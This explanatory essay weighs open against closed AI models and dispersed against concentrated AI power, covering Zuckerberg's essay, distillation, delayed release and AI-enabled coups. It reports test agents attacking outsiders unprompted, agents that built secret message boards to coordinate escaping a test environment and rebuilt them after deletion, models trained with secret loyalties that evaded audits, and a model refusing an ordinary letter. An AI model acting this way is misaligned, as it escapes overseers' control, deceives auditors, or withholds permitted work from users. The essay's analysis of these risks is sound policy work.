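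People also misuse closed models through ordinary accounts, and competitors can copy some of their abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused Moonshot AI of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, keeping Fable's weights closed delayed the spread of its abilities by only a few weeks. Distillation doesn't copy everything, though, and Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking.

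Restrictions in one country may just move people to another country's models. If American companies stopped publishing weights, an attacker could download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 instead. The danger from open models depends on the most capable one that anyone has released, so restricting the others achieves little. In July, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Amodei opposes this because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones who want to do harm.

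Closed developers also stand to gain commercially from closer scrutiny of open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports this and describes the two rivals as aligned in warning Washington about powerful open weights. But tests by AISI and CAISI, which sell no models, support the claim that open models' safeguards do little to stop hacking.

### Rules between open and closed

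One compromise is to delay open release until defences have caught up. A developer would give the model first to people who protect important systems, then to the public as a service, and publish the weights last. OpenAI did part of this in August 2026, when it postponed its Astra model because it had reached critical hacking ability in tests, then released the more permissive model to vetted defenders a few days later. AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

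How long a company should wait before openly releasing a model depends on the danger. Three months might be enough to fix most of the flaws that a new model can find in a web browser, but far too little for factory equipment that nobody updates. For a model that could help someone make a new virus, the delay would have to last until vaccines and other defences were ready, which might mean never publishing it. Delay works only if no competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime. A company that waits a year also gives up most of the commercial benefit of an open release.

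Rules could also set limits by subject. A developer might publish a model that is excellent at writing and programming but knows very little about dangerous viruses, and offer the full version only through a service that checks who its users are. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is feasible for biology. Amodei mentions related research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which might let a developer remove a dangerous part before publishing the rest. Hacking knowledge can't be separated as cleanly, so delaying publication seems the better tool there. Some protections don't involve AI, such as the checks on synthetic DNA orders that Drago and Laine recommend.

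Amodei, setting out Anthropic's position in July 2026, said the company has never advocated banning open weights. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He argues that whether an open model is too risky should depend on its test results.

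In practice, the proposal would probably be stricter on open models than on closed ones, though it sounds neutral. A closed model can pass a test with its filters and monitoring in place, but the Singapore Consensus says that testers have to judge an open model by what it could do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm. Two equally capable models could therefore get different verdicts. If every new model is soon as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, such a test could rule out open releases of the best models without any law that mentions open weights. That may well be the correct result, but it's a bigger restriction than the statement suggests.

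Amodei admits that the tests would also need to apply worldwide. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too. China has much less reason to agree to hacking tests, since its companies' open models are one of its best ways of competing with American AI.

The effect of such a rule on a household depends on how it defines a capable model. If it covers only the few best models at any time, a 31-billion-parameter model on a gaming card will always be exempt, even when it can do what alarmed testers two years earlier. If the rule sets a fixed level of danger, home models will reach it eventually, and developers would then have to remove the dangerous abilities or stop publishing models of that size.

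## Whether dispersed power makes AI safer

Rules that keep the most dangerous models with a few providers also give those providers, and the governments that can direct them, an advantage over everyone else. Some people think this advantage is more dangerous than misuse by individuals. Their balance-of-power argument is that AI is safest when many people hold comparable AI and can check one another.

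Its best-known version appeared on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by the company's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He writes about superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than any human at nearly every mental task. His argument has four premises:

1. No single AI can serve everyone's values, because those values conflict.
2. People with comparable AI check one another, as competitors do in a market or a democracy.
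3. Defenders, such as the police and the army, will have more compute than attackers.
4. People won't use agents they don't trust, so once billions of people use them, developers must have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people want it to.

In his Platformer column *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton points out that the policies Zuckerberg recommends closely match Meta's commercial interests. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a Meta rival. But people without Meta's interests have made arguments similar to Zuckerberg's. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which trustworthy people build one extremely powerful AI before anyone else can, with a "Plural" future, in which almost everyone has access to many powerful AIs. Naam puts the burden of proof on supporters of the Singleton.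 He argues that the fear of runaway AI comes mostly from thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history.

In *All Watched Over*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) worries that power could be concentrated by default, because more computing power makes AI more intelligent. He still thinks no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including the AI itself. He recalls that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked for the National Security Agency, yet Americans later judged that the loss of freedom had not been worth it. Barak also works on safety at OpenAI and wrote the essay after a discussion with Altman, though he says the views are his own.

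The accidents of 2026 make Naam's contrast less sharp. The agents in tests at OpenAI and AISI were nowhere near taking over the world, but they were real systems that attacked outsiders without being asked to.

### Conflicting values

Knapp (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*, quotes Zuckerberg as calling it "literally impossible" for a single superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once. If one neighbour wants a wind turbine and the other wants an unspoiled view, no AI can satisfy both. Giving each neighbour an agent doesn't resolve the conflict, and the one with the better agent may win. People usually settle such conflicts through votes and courts, and a single AI could in principle carry out what the voters decided.

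Safety also requires much less agreement than Zuckerberg's premise suggests. Almost nobody wants an engineered pandemic, so an AI that reliably refused to help cause one would serve nearly everyone's values in that respect. The premise is a good reason not to let one AI, or its owner, settle questions on which people disagree. For this reason, Barak criticises Amodei's suggestion that AI systems might one day decide how to share out resources among people, which Amodei offered as one uncertain possibility. Barak considers this close to a benevolent dictatorship. But the premise doesn't show that many AIs would be easier to control than one.

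### Lawyers and hackers

Zuckerberg supports the second premise with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford much better representation.

He leaves out the case in which everyone has such a lawyer but some people can afford to run it for much longer. Suppose a tenant's case is twice as strong as the landlord's, and the tenant's chance of winning is:

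2 × tenant's compute ÷ (2 × tenant's compute + landlord's compute)

The tenant wins 67% of the time when both sides have equal compute, and 17% of the time when the landlord uses ten times as much. Meta's plan would allow such a gap, since people could buy extra compute at auction.

A judge could limit the damage by capping how much each side may file. But then the fairness would come partly from a judge whom neither side controls, and no one plays that role between a hacker and a hospital. Zuckerberg's other models, markets and democracies, also need someone to enforce contracts and election results. A balance between rivals works best under an authority stronger than any of them, and he distrusts that kind of power.

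His cybersecurity example is stronger. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix their own flaws. A program has a finite number of flaws, and AI may eventually be able to prove mathematically that important software is free of whole classes of them. Until then, who benefits still depends on the timing of releases and fixes. Such proofs also wouldn't prevent break-ins that happen because an employee gives a password to a stranger.

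The third premise, that defenders will have more compute, doesn't guarantee that they will win. Suppose defenders have 100 times as much compute as an attacker but must protect 10,000 hospitals. If every hospital runs different software, the defenders can use only a hundredth as much compute on each one as the attacker can use on a single target. If the hospitals all use the same 50 programs, the defenders can use twice the attacker's total compute on each program and send the fixes to every hospital.

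Nobody can patch the human body in the same way. Zuckerberg would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of new medicines, and change course if harmful uses appeared. Platformer objects that he never explains how to handle a harm that people can't learn from in time, such as an engineered pandemic. This is a serious gap because his approach depends on seeing small failures before large ones.

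The third premise also conflicts with the second. Zuckerberg expects defenders to have better models than the public in some cases, and he wants AI companies to give the government unfinished models before anyone else can use them. The government would then regularly have better AI than its citizens. That might help it catch terrorists, but it would weaken citizens' ability to check it.

### Power over the system

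Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, published a reply to Zuckerberg the same day. According to Shimabukuro (2026), Goertzel agrees with the goal but argues that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. If all the agents run on Meta's machines under Meta's terms, people get access but not power. He compares this to "home ownership in a company town". Even if two customers' agents could bargain on equal terms, Meta could still change both overnight.

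Meta has made some concessions. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether each release meets them. This constrains managers, but it constrains Zuckerberg less, because he controls most of the shareholder votes and so can replace the directors. Meta also released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on the day of the essay and promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Shimabukuro says that Muse Glimmer can run on a personal computer. Meta can't take the model back from people who have a copy, which partly answers Goertzel, but anyone who wants Meta's most capable agent still has to use Meta's service.

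Compute is harder to disperse than weights. A few companies own most of it, including Meta, as Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*. Goodman considers control of compute as powerful a tool of domination as the secret weights that Zuckerberg criticises. She cites a 2024 US Commerce Department report, which found that access to compute is a significant bottleneck even for people working with open models. The Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone* replies from a Southeast Asian perspective. It treats access as only a starting point, since infrastructure, skills and institutions determine who gains power from it.

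### Many copies of one model

Rival AIs can check one another only if they don't all fail in the same way. Suppose each separately developed model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would make it act against people in some situations.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one model is flawed | Chance that most models are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One model, however many people own copies | 10% | 10% |
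| Five independent models | 41% | 0.9% |
| Twenty independent models | 88% | Less than one in a million |

Having more models makes it more likely that at least one is flawed, but much less likely that flawed ones outnumber sound ones. Which matters more depends on whether a single harmful AI can do irreversible damage before the others stop it. If it can, as with a new virus, the middle column measures the danger; otherwise, the last column does. Much of the disagreement between Naam and his opponents is about this question. One reader raised it in a comment under Naam's essay, asking whether a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would make anyone safer.

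The calculation doesn't depend on the number of owners. If a million households run Kimi K3, they all share any flaw it has. Models from different companies aren't fully independent either, because developers train on much of the same text and sometimes distil each other's models. Zuckerberg wants several laboratories whose models have different values, which would help, but he also defends distillation, which would make their models more alike.

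Copies of the same model may also help each other instead of competing. Platformer reports that agents in OpenAI's tests set up secret message boards to coordinate hacking out of the test environment, and rebuilt the boards after the company deleted them. These agents all belonged to one company. Agents that work for different people would have more reason to report each other, but nobody has shown that they would do so if they have the same weights.

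### Trust is weak evidence of safety

The fourth premise is that wide adoption would show that agents are aligned with their users. Zuckerberg writes that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He has a fair complaint about how some models behave now, citing one that refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. People would soon notice that sort of failure and choose another agent.

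They would be much less likely to notice an agent that was subtly worse for them, as the sponsored-book experiment and *Project Deal* suggest. Having many users doesn't solve this. If a billion conversations pass without a certain kind of failure, the true rate is probably below three in a billion for similar conversations. But those conversations are almost no evidence of how an agent would behave given the chance to take control of a power grid, because none of them offered that chance.

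Experts have trouble detecting deliberate deception too. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of three sizes that researchers trained to secretly favour a particular person or group. Auditors who questioned the models did better when they knew whom a model favoured, but still mostly failed to detect the loyalty. Examining the training data for planted examples worked much better. This limits what ownership can do for safety, since someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights without the data. Public models such as Apertus, whose developers published their data preparation methods, make such checks easier.

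Even a perfectly loyal agent can be dangerous if its user wants to hurt people. Zuckerberg allows for "important legal and safety boundaries", but somebody has to set them for everyone. His plan therefore includes some of the centralised values he objects to, and he and his rivals disagree about how many there should be.

Platformer's main criticism is that Zuckerberg redefines safety as a question of who holds AI, when it also matters whether anyone can control it. Tech Times, which Shimabukuro quotes, similarly objects that an agent that escapes "is not safer because its weights are downloadable". Zuckerberg does discuss control, and he wants laboratories to watch self-improving systems carefully. But if an agent can deceive its owner, giving everyone a copy doesn't make it easier for anyone to control.

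### An AI that improves itself

Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest case for his argument, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable and each more capable version improves itself further. He supposes that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined, even with only a fraction of the world's compute.

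An AI that uses its compute 100 times as efficiently as everyone else needs just under 1% of the total to match the other 99%. To prevent this, Zuckerberg proposes that companies build a great deal of compute and commit the significant majority of it to people's own goals, leaving enough for self-improvement to keep up with competitors. But if 80% goes to people and 20% to self-improving AI, that AI needs to be only a little more than four times as efficient to outweigh everyone else.

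So people need both a majority of the chips and quick access to new methods for their agents. If the AI doubles its efficiency every month and others copy each advance a month later, its lead is twofold, and its 20% of the chips does the work of 40%. People still have twice as much effective compute. If copying takes three months, the lead is eightfold and the AI has twice as much as everyone else. Zuckerberg himself says that competitors absorb innovations "within months". That may be fast enough for ordinary competition but too slow here.

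More thinking doesn't directly give an AI system more power, because the system still needs factories, laboratories and people to act in the world. Efficiency gains may also slow long before they reach a hundredfold. But under these conditions the balance of power depends mainly on how fast improvements spread and what they allow an AI to do, and Zuckerberg doesn't offer a way to control either.

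### The case for fewer hands

If dangerous AI is coming anyway, it may be easier to manage with fewer people building it, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who won't agree to slow down. If each of five laboratories independently has a 90% chance of keeping to a pause, the chance that all five do is 59%. With 50 laboratories, it is 0.5%.

Events in September 2026 gave partial support to this. Amodei published an essay asking the leading companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, more cautiously. But the White House resisted, and Beijing called it fearmongering. Yank-Jacobs adds that Zuckerberg stayed out and argued that markets already give companies good enough reasons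 to keep AI under control. In July, according to Platformer, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Meta's own vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, had signed a statement asking the US government for a way to slow development. A few people agreed on the principle within days, but opposition from one large company and two governments was enough to put the result in doubt.

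*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines the most extreme form of concentration, in which Western countries merge their AGI efforts into one project. This would end the race between Western companies, which might otherwise skimp on safety to release a model first. If pooling compute gave the project a long lead over China, it could also pause at the most dangerous point. It would have fewer systems to protect from theft, and the US government would help protect them.

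Forethought finds a counterargument to nearly all of this:

- China might respond by merging its own projects, which could cancel the lead, or by trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan.
- Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might make the merged project slower.
- A single project would be a more tempting target, so it might face earlier and more serious attempts to steal its weights.
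- Competition can improve safety as well as harm it. Companies expose each other's failures and publish safety research to look more responsible.

Regulation could also slow the race between several companies without merging them. The paper concludes that the overall effect is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It suggests ways to reduce that power, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But it considers this less reliable than real competition, because a single project could change its policy, while competing companies must sell to survive.

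### A ruler with nothing to fear

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), the alignment researcher Seth Herd suggests that one person with secure control of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might be less dangerous than many people with powerful AI. This goes further than most supporters of central control do.

One of the argument's two parts concerns rulers' incentives. Past rulers faced rivals who might kill them, needed their subjects' labour and got bad information from flatterers. Herd blames these pressures for most of the suffering rulers caused, and thinks more people died of mismanagement than of malice. For example, an official in the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Khrushchev to triple meat production, and did it by slaughtering so many animals that later production collapsed. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals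 to fear, no need to exploit anyone and an honest adviser, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Most people care a little about others, so Herd expects such a ruler to behave well and to improve over time. He puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10%.

Herd admits that this is an uncertain guess. Nobody has ever held power of this kind, so there is nothing to test it against. One commenter calls the argument wishful thinking because a good person won't hurt others even when it would be profitable, and many rulers failed that test. The people most likely to win a race for absolute power may also be worse than average, as Herd partly accepts. Even a kind ruler would leave everyone else dependent on the ruler's goodwill, like a slave with a kind master.

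Permanence is a bigger problem than the size of Herd's estimate. Voters can usually replace a terrible president after a few years, but a terrible ruler who can never lose power might last for centuries, so even a 1% chance of one is a very large risk. Herd calls rule by one person at most the best of several bad options and would prefer to slow or pause AI development. He would also rather have a small group in charge than one person, ideally under democratic direction.

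The other part of the argument is stronger. Guns gave each owner a small, fixed amount of power, but an AI that can design new weapons or a better AI could give its owner far more. One of millions of owners may be willing to use it that way, and whoever strikes first may win. Preventing this would require close monitoring of every site with enough chips or manufacturing equipment, and whoever did the monitoring would hold the concentrated power that dispersal was supposed to prevent. Herd accepts that people might run the monitoring jointly, using encryption and AI inspectors that anyone could verify, but knows of no proposal detailed enough to rely on.

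Herd limits this argument to AI that can improve itself or invent weapons that threaten humanity. He thinks open models below that level, including current ones, probably make the world safer by spreading power.

### Coups without soldiers

Herd worries less than most people about how someone would get absolute power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) study that question in *AI-enabled coups*. Today, even dictators need other people to keep them in power. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize control in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Coup leaders with AI that could fight, plan and administer as well as people can would not need anyone's cooperation.

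Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to them alone. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI that appears to serve everybody. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy and hack opponents. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and even established democracies would be at risk.

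Hidden loyalties spread easily because AI systems take little effort to copy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), in its account of the report, explains that an entire AI workforce could be copied from a few compromised systems. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that executives may be most tempted to plant such loyalties when their company suddenly pulls ahead. It adds that American computer crime law may not clearly cover employees who tamper with a model they have permission to work on.

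Like Davidson's group, Zuckerberg worries about laboratories that keep powerful models for themselves, which he considers the most dangerous scenario. But his idea of alignment, in which an agent simply pursues its user's goals, could make coups easier. Such an agent would help a general plan a takeover, while one that followed rules against helping anyone seize power illegally would refuse. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce such rules, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

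The two dangers, a harmful AI and a power-hungry person, can also combine. A commenter on the *AI-enabled coups* post argues that anyone who uses AI to seize a country would have to trust it and could not easily have people supervise it. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself.

### One controller

Suppose a single project, under one government, runs the only frontier models, and everyone else uses older ones. If its AI turns harmful, the project can shut it all down at once without worrying that a competitor will pull ahead. But only the project's own staff can examine the system, so they have to notice the problem first, and they might be unwilling to report a failure that could end the project. Under the 10% assumption, a flaw affects every frontier system in the world, and there is no sound model of equal ability to help find or fight it.

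A person who wants to seize power needs to control only that project. Its leader or the president could do this by replacing a few managers and changing the model's instructions, or by secretly altering its training. Courts and legislators could object, but they would be using weaker AI than the people they were trying to stop. Preventing this depends on safeguards the project adopted before anyone wanted to break them, such as requiring several officials to approve any change to the model.

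### Five providers

Suppose five companies each train their own frontier model and sell access to everyone. If one company's AI turns harmful, customers can switch to the other four, whose models can help investigate and repair the damage. The company can also shut its model down quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This arrangement is weakest before the company admits there is a problem, because it would lose customers by stopping and, in a race, has a reason to hope the problem is minor.

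If the harm is a pandemic, the other four models may only be able to help with the response, and having five laboratories creates five chances of an accident. If the flaw came from data or methods that all five shared, switching to another model wouldn't help either.

A chief executive who planted a secret loyalty in one company's model might control about a fifth of the most capable AI, and the other companies could expose or resist it. If a government used two providers for its weapons and checked each system's decisions against the other's, someone inside one company would have difficulty taking over, but the government's own leader could seize power much more easily. In June 2026, one government got two competing companies to restrict their newest models within two weeks. Five companies under the same government may provide only one check on its power, so it matters whether some of them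 are based in other countries.

The companies could also conspire with each other. The same small circle that backed a slowdown within days could agree on something worse.

### Millions of owners

In the third scenario, millions of people and organisations run capable models on machines they control. If one household's AI turns harmful, it starts with very little compute, and many others may be able to resist it. But nobody can switch off every copy. The harmful AI could copy itself onto poorly protected machines, rent more chips with stolen money or recruit other agents with the same weights. If it can do only ordinary damage, this may be tolerable, as computer viruses are. If it can improve itself quickly or help make a weapon that nobody can defend against, having a million places where this might begin is much worse than having five.

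Broad individual ownership gives a would-be ruler the hardest task at first, because there is no central model to alter and no company that can order every citizen's agent to stop working. Privately owned AI could help people plan protests, preserve evidence or keep a local government running. Herd compares it to private gun ownership, which can't defeat an army but may make oppression harder. He doubts the comparison would hold with superintelligence, because a ruler could manipulate public opinion so well that acts of resistance inspired nobody.

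The ruler might also already have better AI, and far more copies of it, than any household. Equal ownership might not last either, since the first owner whose AI could improve itself might overtake the rest and gain sole control by force.

The three worlds can overlap. Five providers could run the most dangerous models while households owned weaker ones, which is roughly the situation in December 2026. A home model wouldn't stop a superintelligence, but journalists, judges or election officials could use it to examine evidence without relying on a company or government that might be involved in the plot.
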